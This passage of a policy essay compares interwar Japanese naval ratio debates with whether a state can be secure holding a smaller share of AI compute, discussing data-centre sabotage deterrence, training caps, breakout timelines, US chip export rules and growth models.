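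A favourable ratio of warships could not protect Japan from being cut off from foreign oil. Iwamura contrasts this weakness with an 1894 memorandum in which Vice-Admiral Arichi argued that no enemy could send a strong fleet to East Asia in a war, because most of the coal there came from Japan. Once ships burned oil, Japan depended on foreign suppliers. The United States could then threaten Japan's survival without sending a fleet, but the naval staff's calculations had covered only an enemy that came to fight.

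### What Pearl Harbor did to the ratio

Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, attacked the Americans at Pearl Harbor instead of waiting for them near Japan. According to Zimm, two of his aims were to shock the American public into accepting a settlement and to keep the Pacific Fleet from interfering for at least six months while Japan conquered territory to the south.

The attack greatly improved Japan's ratio in battleships. Before it, Japan had ten capital ships and the United States had 17 battleships in commission, a ratio of 59 percent. The attack sank five American battleships and damaged three. Zimm estimates that after four months the Americans could have assembled 12 against Japan's 11, which included the new *Yamato*, for a ratio of 92 percent. In the second half of 1942 the ratio was 11 to 15, or 73 percent, so Japan was still above the naval staff's threshold in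 the ships that had mattered most to the treaty negotiators.

As believers in the threshold would expect, the American battleships did not cross the Pacific to fight the Japanese line that year. Zimm argues that American admirals, using the methods the Naval War College taught, would have found they no longer had an assured margin. But he also gives other reasons: the fleet was short of tankers and escorts, the older battleships could not keep up with the carriers, and Admiral Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, was reluctant to risk the battleships in confined waters. Admiral King, his superior in Washington, repeatedly wanted to use them.

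The battleship ratio also no longer showed who was winning. In June 1942 Japan attacked Midway, which is much closer to Pearl Harbor than to Tokyo, and lost four carriers. Its ships were again far from their home yards in the Solomon Islands, where the two navies fought for months.

### What the two countries built

The American plan for a war against both Germany and Japan was to deal with Germany first and to begin the full counterattack in the Pacific only after July 1943. By then, according to the Japanese forecast, Japan's fleet would be about 50 percent as large as the American fleet. The United States would then have the 100 percent margin over Japan that the General Board had wanted before the Washington Conference.

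In October 1943 the military writer Hanson Baldwin compared the two sides' forces and concluded that the Allies had benefited from the passage of time. Dominion's *Comparison of Strengths* (1943) reports that he expected their superiority to grow even faster in 1944 and a major offensive to come within six months. The Americans landed in the Gilbert Islands in November. In June 1944 they destroyed most of Japan's carrier air power in the Philippine Sea, and in October they destroyed much of its surface fleet at Leyte Gulf.

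Cargo ships and tankers also mattered, because the planners of 1922 had expected the crossing to take every tanker the country had. Between 1942 and 1945, American yards built about 32 million tons of merchant ships and Japanese yards about 3.3 million. American industry therefore enlarged the fleet and reduced the handicap of distance, on which both the 60 and 70 percent arguments depended.

### Whether 70 percent was ever enough

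Some evidence suggests that the threshold was real but short-lived. Japanese army officers seized Manchuria in 1931. One of their leaders, Ishiwara Kanji, told the former finance minister Kaya Okinori that he had first looked at the American navy and judged it too short of cruisers to intervene. Iwamura notes that Japan had about 70 percent of American strength then, because the London treaty had delayed the American heavy cruisers and the Depression had cut the navy's budget.

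But the United States may have stayed out for other reasons, since it had little trade to lose in Manchuria. The Japanese fleet was also not ready for the battle it had planned. Its battleships still carried old, weak shells, and some smaller warships had entered service with only part of their ammunition or none. The navy kept these weaknesses secret, so the size of the fleet could deter an enemy even if the fleet could not have fought for long. Ishiwara's judgment is evidence that a favourable ratio made some Japanese officers bolder, but not that Japan would have won a battle with a 70 percent ratio.

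Nobody ever tested the threshold. A test would have required an American fleet with a margin of less than 50 percent to sail for Japanese waters and meet a Japanese fleet that had stayed at home. Instead, Japan attacked Hawaii and then had to defend a line from the Aleutians to the South Pacific. The Naval Submarine League's *The Japanese Attacks on Pearl Harbor and the Philippines* argues that both attacks were unnecessary mistakes. If Japan had left American territory alone, the United States might have entered the war later, or with a less determined public.

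This explains why the Japanese lost their advantage so soon in 1942. It does not vindicate the 70 percent figure, however, because American planners had years earlier given up the dash to Manila that would have tested it. A Japanese fleet that stayed near home would probably have waited until 1943 or 1944 and then met an enemy two or three times its size. Japan also could not have waited that long without oil, and taking the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies meant defending the sea routes to them.

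The evidence is strongest for Kato Tomosaburo's view that industry would decide a long war. The Japanese navy's own forecast implied that Japan's ratio would fall by ten points a year in 1942 and 1943. At that rate, a fleet that started at 70 percent would fall to any given level one year later than a fleet that started at 60. At the 20-point loss forecast for 1944, the higher starting ratio would delay the decline by six months.

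Output alone does not explain why the Americans needed almost two years to begin their main advance, or why they did not settle for peace in the meantime. Japan's early strength gained it time, and Yamamoto hoped that the American public would give up before the new ships arrived. The extra ten points could have been decisive in a short war. But Japan could not make the war short, and its attack on Pearl Harbor made the Americans far less willing to end it early.

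## The case that some amount of AI compute is enough

Japan needed warships because little else could stop an American fleet. A state with much less AI compute than its rival may have other ways to protect itself. It could be secure if it can disable the rival's data centres, if it needs compute only for jobs that take a fixed amount, or if it belongs to an agreement that keeps everyone's AI too weak to threaten other countries.

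### Disabling what one cannot match

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They argue that a state with sole control of it might overpower every other state, even those with nuclear weapons. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, by covert interference, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack. A government that expects this has less reason to try for a monopoly. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

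A state can make this threat without matching the leader's compute, because disabling a data centre takes spies, hackers and missiles, and a state can have plenty of those with few AI chips. If it could reliably stop any project that endangered it, it would be as safe with 30 percent of its rival's compute as with 70 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such projects are vulnerable because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have weak security and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) illustrates the scale with an estimate that a single site in Indiana runs the equivalent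 of 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts.

The same article reports that in March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, which caused regional outages. A country that is not a leading AI power was therefore able to damage the infrastructure of one of the world's richest companies. But these sites were close to Iran, and an outage is much less serious than the end of a national AI project. Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

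Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restart training from the last good copy of a model. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state can rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

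If sabotage only slows a project, the compute ratio matters again. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and its rival six, and each can disable three of the other's. The leader is left with seven and the rival with three, so the rival falls from 60 percent of the leader's compute to 43 percent. If each can instead disable 30 percent of the other's compute, the ratio stays at 60 percent. Sabotage improves the weaker party's ratio only if that party is better at sabotage or harder to sabotage, just as the Japanese navy had to sink more ships than it lost in the fighting before the main battle.

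Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and a rival that insists on doing it reveals its intentions. They want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. But a government can hardly count on its rival staying vulnerable. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure, as a leader would if it wanted to escape the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if such measures put covert sabotage and cyberattacks out of reach, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

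Another difficulty is knowing when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. Or they might miss a new model design that brought China to superintelligence with no unusual increase in hardware. He gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost so much less than American models, an improvement that counting chips would not have revealed.

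Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, and that most projections have this taking months to years. They also say that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their reply is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does not help a state that wants to rely on sabotage instead of compute. If it missed the warning signs, a state with nearly as much compute as its rival might still catch up, but one with 30 percent probably could not.

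Inspections would help, and "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat works only if a state can tell when its rival has gone too far, and it may need inspections to tell.

The critics also question where the red line for AI would be. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable. For AI, Hendrycks proposes drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But companies already use AI to help with research, and MIRI expects this help to increase smoothly. A rival could therefore go from a little automation to nearly complete automation without taking any single step that seemed worth a war.

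Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise line. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has brought down its power grid with a cyberattack. This shows that a vague threat can coexist with peace, but it is weaker evidence that the threat produced the peace. A rival might have had little to gain from attacking the grid, while the possible gain in a race for superintelligence would be enormous.

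A state might also be too frightened to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could lead to nuclear retaliation. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a different result with a simple game played once between the United States and China. Both countries do best economically if they cooperate, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both choose sabotage. The game gives a reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but it doesn't show that a state with little compute would be safe afterwards.

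### Tasks that take a fixed amount

A state may also have enough compute if more would not make it safer. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of this kind of sufficiency. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided that the United States needed enough of them to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet surprise attack. He thought this ability would be enough to deter such an attack.

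In his annual statement to Congress in early 1968, McNamara estimated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads, or their equivalent, would do to the Soviet Union, assuming a population of 247 million.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Percentage of population | Percentage of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15 | 59 |
| 200 | 52 | 21 | 72 |
| 400 | 74 | 30 | 76 |
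| 800 | 96 | 39 | 77 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44 | 77 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47 | 77 |

The first 400 warheads destroy almost all the industry that warheads could reach, and the next 1,200 raise the share destroyed by only one percentage point. Deaths also rise more slowly, because each additional warhead falls on a smaller town, but they do not level off as sharply. The first 400 warheads kill 74 million people and the next 1,200 kill another 42 million. The figure of 400 therefore depends partly on where the damage levels off and partly on McNamara's judgment about how much destruction would deter the Soviet government, though 200 warheads would have met his own standard.

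At a press conference on 27 January 1969, President Richard Nixon said that he preferred the word "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". But his government still defined sufficiency partly by comparison with the Soviet Union. In June he approved National Security Decision Memorandum 16, which listed criteria for sufficiency. One was that the Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more death and damage in a nuclear war than it would itself suffer. To meet that criterion, the United States might need more weapons whenever the Soviet Union built more.

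McNamara's table also counts only the warheads that reach their targets. If a fraction *s* of them survives the enemy's first strike and gets past its defences, a country that wants to deliver 400 needs

400 / *s*

in total. That is 1,000 if *s* is 0.4, and 2,000 if better Soviet missiles reduce it to 0.2. The damage needed for deterrence is a fixed amount, but the arsenal needed to inflict it is not. It can still be much smaller than the rival's if the weapons are hard to find and destroy, as they are on submarines.

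Some uses of compute level off in a similar way because there is only so much work to do. Suppose a government wants an AI model to read 100 million medical records of 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which it stores what it has learned, needs about two operations per parameter for each token. The whole job takes

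10^8 × 5,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^23 operations.

At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a state with 100,000 chips would finish in about 42 minutes, and one with 60,000 would take about 69. If the government needs the result once a month, both states have far more compute than the task requires. Translating official documents and monitoring power stations also take a fixed amount of compute, and checking a country's own software for weaknesses may too. Training a particular model takes a fixed amount as well, although a state with less compute has to wait longer for it.

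Work done against an opponent is different, because the amount of compute a state needs depends on what the opponent has. If two states use AI to outguess each other in a battle, neither can decide in advance how much compute will be enough. The Japanese naval staff made the same distinction when it set separate demands for submarines and heavy cruisers.

Compute may also matter less where something else causes most of the delay. Mazarr argues that many benefits of advanced AI will take years to become real advantages, since people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design with one unit of compute, and another eight years to test and produce. A leader with ten units would cut the design time to 0.2 years and a rival with six would cut it to 0.33, so they would finish in 8.2 and 8.33 years, about seven weeks apart. If all ten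 years were design work that compute could speed up, the leader would finish in one year and the rival in 1.67, a difference of eight months.

The saturation argument is therefore weakest for software, which needs little manufacturing, and especially for AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state whose AI systems could do this research by themselves might leave its rivals far behind. Mazarr replies that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance will give one side complete superiority. If he is right, a state that fell behind in some fields could recover. He admits that a single decisive threshold would change this, and nobody can yet rule one out.

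There is a further objection to the nuclear comparison. A few hundred warheads were enough because they could destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation, and a data centre has no equivalent use. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this difference into a formula. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a government strikes first only if victory is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

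where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost of acting. If π is 0.1, I is 5 and D is 100, V* is 950. Doubling D raises it to 1,850. In the paper's model of an AI race there is no retaliation, and a state that waits does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. D therefore drops out, and even a terrible expected disaster does not make a government more willing to hold back.

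A state with little compute could still retaliate by other means. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to keep a credible deterrent without leading in AI. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate in many ways after an AI-enabled attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race. Another RAND study suggests a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could later overtake the winner if it were slightly better at withstanding accidents and disruption.

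These proposals make a smaller share of compute more tolerable by adding other kinds of strength. The RAND writers are also advising the United States, which is ahead, and Mazarr still wants it to invest enough "to avoid falling decisively behind". His strategy might not protect a country that started with 30 percent of American compute.

### A low limit for everyone

An absolute limit on AI training is another way to deal with the danger. If AI threatens other countries only above some level of capability, and an agreement keeps everyone below that level, a state with less compute would be poorer than its rival but not necessarily less safe.

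Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted such a treaty in 2023. It would ban anyone from developing an AI system with more than 10^24 operations. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 would have to show that they were following safety rules. Both limits would be the same for every country, and the parties would review them at least once a year. A state with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example could reach the upper limit in about seven hours, and one with 60,000 could reach it in under twelve, so the difference between them would hardly matter for training.

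*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a stricter draft that Scher and his colleagues at MIRI were working on. It would ban large training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and forbid much AI research. Countries would put their AI chips in facilities that an international agency could watch, and the agency would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. The draft also limits small holdings, drawing the line at the equivalent of eight H100s (a widely used AI chip), which together cost about $200,000 to $300,000.

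The line is low because a low cap on training takes fewer chips to break. At the same speeds as before, eight chips would need almost ten years to perform 10^24 operations, but 320 chips could do it in 90 days. Scher's rule of thumb is that one H100 uses about as much electricity as a home, so 320 would use about as much as a large village. He thinks inspectors could find the biggest data centres fairly easily, but he is much less sure about small ones.

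A hidden run of this size would be dangerous only if the cap were close to the dangerous level. If danger began at 3 × 10^26 operations, a cheater would need 300 times as much computation, or about 96,000 chips for 90 days, which is much harder to hide. A low cap leaves a safety margin against cheating, but better training methods shrink it. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a 300-fold margin would disappear in a little over eight years. This is why Miotti and Wasil provide for regular reviews and why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher says verifying a research ban looks hard and calls it one of the plan's weak points.

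The cap also has to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher explains that until then, an agreement could ban training and leave other uses of compute alone. After that, the agreement must also restrict how people use the model. Total compute then matters again, because a state with more chips can run more copies. Even with safer models, running ten copies to a rival's six might give a state some military advantage, so shares of compute would affect more than prosperity.

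*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, opposes any binding limits. A state could leave an agreement openly, as Japan left the naval treaties, or cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The article argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count doesn't show what it can do. This is a good reason to doubt a limit on capability but a weaker objection to limits on chips, which people can count. Even so, the same number of chips may produce better models each year.

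The article also claims that the naval treaties favored whoever was willing to leave them. The Japanese navy's 1941 forecast that the Americans would build much faster than Japan suggests the opposite. Leaving an agreement helps a weaker power only if it can use its head start before the other side catches up.

Governments would also have to agree on how much cheating they could tolerate. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Americans wanted seven. He argues that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty rather than results from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check. The dispute resembles the one over naval ratios of 60 and 70 percent, except that the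 two sides failed to compromise and still signed a partial treaty.

Daley also doubts that the leading AI power would want limits if it expected its lead to bring lasting dominance. A smaller share can be enough under a low cap, but the larger party has to agree to the cap first.

### Breakout

A state may also attempt breakout, which means leaving the agreement and racing to the forbidden capability with the chips it already holds. The common cap on training then no longer protects anyone, and each side's total compute determines how quickly it can reach the capability.

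Suppose a forbidden training run would take the larger party six months. A state with a fraction *r* of that party's compute would need 6/*r* months for the same run. The table shows how far behind the state would finish if it started on the same day, and if it started two months later because it took that long to notice the larger party's run.

| Compute relative to the larger party | Months for the run | Months behind, same start | Months behind, starting two months later |
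|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 8.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A state with less compute than its rival cannot win this race if both start at the same time and train in the same way. Its share can be enough only if it can tolerate being a few months behind, or if it can stop the rival before its training run ends. Quick detection and the ability to apply pressure matter more for stopping the rival than the state's own chips do.

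The gap also helps the larger party. If a state with 60 percent breaks out first, the larger party can start up to four months afterward and still finish no later. If the smaller state has 70 percent, the larger party has only 2.6 months to notice. As with Tokyo and Manila, the extra ten points make one side safer at the other's expense.

Whether a gap of 2.6 or four months matters depends on what a state can do with a lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States in AI, and that lead had not enabled the Americans to dominate China. But a defender of "Superintelligence Strategy" replied beneath their article that a small gap in time becomes a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. If capability doubles once a year, for example, a four-month lead makes the leader 26 percent more capable, and a 2.6-month lead makes it 16 percent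 more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same leads make the leader 16 times and about six times as capable.

Both parties might also obtain more chips during the race. If each added a fifth of the larger party's original compute every month, the larger party would finish in 4.2 months, a state that began with 70 percent of that compute in 5.0, and one that began with 60 percent in 5.3. Starting with 60 percent instead of 70 would then delay a state by only about ten days. If only the larger party could add chips, it would finish 4.4 months ahead of a state with 70 percent and 5.8 months ahead of one with 60. Access to chip factories could therefore matter more than the shares in the agreement, much as shipyards mattered more than the treaty ratio after 1941.

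Cutting everyone's total compute would not remove the gap either. With a tenth of the chips, the larger party would need five years for the forbidden run, and a state with 60 percent as much compute would finish more than three years later. But the other members would have those five years to discover the violation and respond, unless the violator quickly bought or built more chips. MIRI's proposal to set the red line at chip production or large concentrations of compute, before anyone trains a dangerous model, would also give them more time to respond, because the violation would be visible earlier.

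No official or analyst appears to have named a percentage of a rival's compute that would be enough. The breakout example at least shows what anyone choosing a percentage would have to know. If the run takes the larger party *T* months, the smaller party notices after *d* months and it can safely be *L* months behind, it needs

*r* ≥ *T* / (*T* + *L* − *d*).

If a state takes two months to detect a rival's six-month run, 60 percent of the rival's compute is enough as long as the state can safely be six months behind. If it can safely be only 4.6 months behind, it needs 70 percent. If it can't safely be two months behind, even equal compute is not enough.

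## The case that relative compute matters without limit

In September 2022 the American government stopped treating a limited lead in computer chips as enough. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the policy had been to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, but the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the advanced chips that process and store data. Later that year the government imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China.

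The older policy was a form of sufficiency, though for the leader rather than the weaker party. Once American customers had chips two generations better, officials could let companies sell the old ones abroad. Under the new policy, officials treat any further sale as harmful, however large the American lead. In a later essay in Foreign Affairs, Sullivan wrote that American officials had for decades assumed that China was in the same race a few steps behind, and that their own lead was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining". On that assumption, the United States could sell its older chips without endangering its lead.

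In the speech, Sullivan argued only that these chips were "foundational" to other technologies and offered no calculation. The case for an unlimited lead is much stronger if a small advantage in AI compute can grow into a large one.

### The present ratio

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute between 9:1 and 12:1. On that estimate, China would have 8 to 11 percent as much compute as the United States, a far lower ratio than anyone asked the Japanese navy to accept.

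Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a somewhat higher figure for China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. China's share is therefore about 14 percent of the American share, a ratio of about 7:1 in favour of the United States. The estimate counts chips by location, so China's share doesn't include computers that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

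Smuggling makes the ratio uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of about 2 million. If that total corresponds to a ratio of 10:1, then with everything else unchanged, the ratio would be about 12:1 at the bottom of the smuggling range and 7:1 at the top. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of China's total, but it thinks smuggling probably can't come close to closing the gap with the largest American companies.

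Estimates of Chinese production differ even more. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Nobody can count AI chips nearly as confidently as Hughes could count battleships in 1921, so a rule that depends on the ratio may be wrong from the day it takes effect.

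### Export rules that set a ratio

President Trump's second administration partly returned to the older policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Sullivan had called a lead of about that size outdated.

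The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, gives the details. The bureau, which runs American export controls, had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now considers applications case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's performance. Among other conditions, the seller must certify that its shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of its shipments of that product to American customers.

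The rule applies something like a naval ratio of 10:5 to sales of one product rather than to total holdings. American companies buy newer chips that China can't have, so total compute would not settle at 2:1. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the rule could allow as many as 2 million H200s into China. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so sales on that scale would roughly double China's compute. A ratio of 10:1 would become 5:1 if American companies bought nothing in the meantime, and something in between if they kept buying.

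Phillips-Robins, who advised President Biden's commerce secretary on export controls, and Tan accept that the administration wants to sell chips. They would match the quality of exported chips to what China can mass-produce, and limit the number so that the overall ratio stays around 8:1 or 9:1. They chose this range because it is slightly below the existing ratio, much as Hughes started from the existing fleets. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, had already proposed holding China to 10 percent of the American total. Moolenaar later introduced a bill that would also limit the quality of exports, to 110 percent of a level based on the chips China can produce at scale, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

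Each of these figures is the most that an American thinks China should have, not an estimate of what China would need to be safe. Others still hold Sullivan's view and want no target. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues for withholding powerful chips such as Nvidia's B30A from China to maximise the American advantage.

By late 2026 few H200s had reached China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips. But the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter. It also said that it was no longer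 shipping them, but did not explain why.

On the figures above, those 600,000 chips would have raised China's total by about 30 percent. The Chinese government apparently considered it more important to depend less on American technology. A government that believed every point of the ratio mattered would have found this a hard choice, unless it expected its own chip industry to give it more compute later.

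The Americans meanwhile tightened the rules on renting computing power. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes a rule issued on 16 November that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies a significant volume of computing. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 570 of the fastest chips covered by the January rule, at 21,000 units each. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

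### How a lead could feed itself

Compute can run AI systems that do AI research. If those systems find better ways to train models, the same chips can then run more capable systems, which find the next improvements sooner. Money can have a similar compounding effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have used their fast-growing revenue and funding to expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two do together.

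Whether a lead widens depends on how growth responds to capability. Suppose the leading state's capability, *x*, starts at 1 and the smaller state's, *y*, starts at 0.6, in proportion to their compute. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, with dx/dt = x and dy/dt = y, each multiplies by the same factor in any period, so the ratio stays at 60 percent.

Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises in proportion to capability, because more capable systems are also better at research. Then dx/dt = x², and a state that starts at *x*₀ reaches

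x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

At *t* = 0.5 the leader has 2 and the smaller state has 0.86, or 43 percent as much. At *t* = 0.9 the leader has 10 and the smaller state has 1.3, or 13 percent as much, even though neither side has attacked the other or changed its policy.

Copying reduces the leader's advantage. Suppose the smaller state also gains *d* times the difference in capability per unit of time by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or stealing its models. The table shows the smaller state's ratio with no copying and with *d* = 1.

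| Time | Exponential | Exponential, with copying | Squared | Squared, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 76% | 43% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 84% | 13% | 41% |

Copying eventually closes the gap if growth is exponential, but only delays the smaller state's decline if growth is squared. In the squared model, the ratio *r* changes at a rate of (1 − *r*)(*d* − *y*), so the smaller state gains ground while *d* is greater than *y* and loses it once *y* exceeds *d*. To keep up, it would have to keep increasing the rate at which it copies.

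The squared model has no threshold short of equality. A state that starts with 99 percent of the leader's capability falls to 91 percent at *t* = 0.9, 50 percent at *t* = 0.99 and 9 percent at *t* = 0.999. A government that believed in this model would be alarmed by any deficit, and more alarmed by a widening one. It could conclude, as the Japanese navy did in 1941, that it had to act before the ratio fell further.

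More reassuringly, the same equation implies that the smaller state follows the leader's path at a fixed delay. Written as x(t) = 1 / (1/x₀ − t), it gives a delay of 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67 units of time, so the leader reaches a capability of 10 at *t* = 0.9 and the smaller state reaches it at *t* = 1.57. The delay is 0.43 if the smaller state starts at 70 percent of the leader's capability, and 0.01 if it starts at 99 percent. The ratio collapses because the leader's progress speeds up, even though the delay stays the same.

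So the squared model makes a small deficit dangerous only if the leader can do something decisive within that delay. The leader's capability also becomes infinite in the model at *t* = 1, which can't happen. Growth must slow at some point, and once the leader stops improving, the smaller state catches up after the same fixed delay, unless the leader has used the time to prevent it.

Growth might instead follow dx/dt = xᵃ with an exponent other than 2. If *a* is greater than 1, the ratio of the smaller state to the larger falls, and if *a* equals 1, it stays the same. If *a* is less than 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, the ratio rises even if the smaller state copies nothing. With *a* = 0.5, it rises from 60 percent to 71 percent at *t* = 0.9 and to 93 percent at *t* = 10. Much of the disagreement about relative compute is therefore about whether *a* is above or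 below 1, and nobody knows its value for AI research done mainly by AI.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the consequences of squared growth for whole economies rather than for compute. He asks whether a country could, just by growing and without attacking anyone, gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

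His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. An economy normally can't turn its output into more workers quickly, but one with AGI could build them. More output would mean more labour, which would in turn produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

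Trade is the first difficulty. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the Americans. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the Americans about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent is 200 percent, so he must be multiplying the ratio of the American economy to the rest, from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 percent.)

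By Epoch AI's count of where AI chips have gone since 2022, the United States already has well over half of AI compute. But it can't make those chips by itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly all the computing power behind AI models depends on chips from one foundry in Taiwan. Davidson argues that a country with more than half of the total could withstand separating from its suppliers. If every country's output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the total, and growth would be so fast that it would soon recover. It could also threaten to separate to get better terms of trade.

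He takes copying more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can adopt others' inventions, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. In AI, the announcement of OpenAI's o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, and a developer who can buy access to a rival's model can train on its answers. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. If a German manufacturer used an American model to design robots for its own factories, the robots and the experience of making them would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies extending current chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries.

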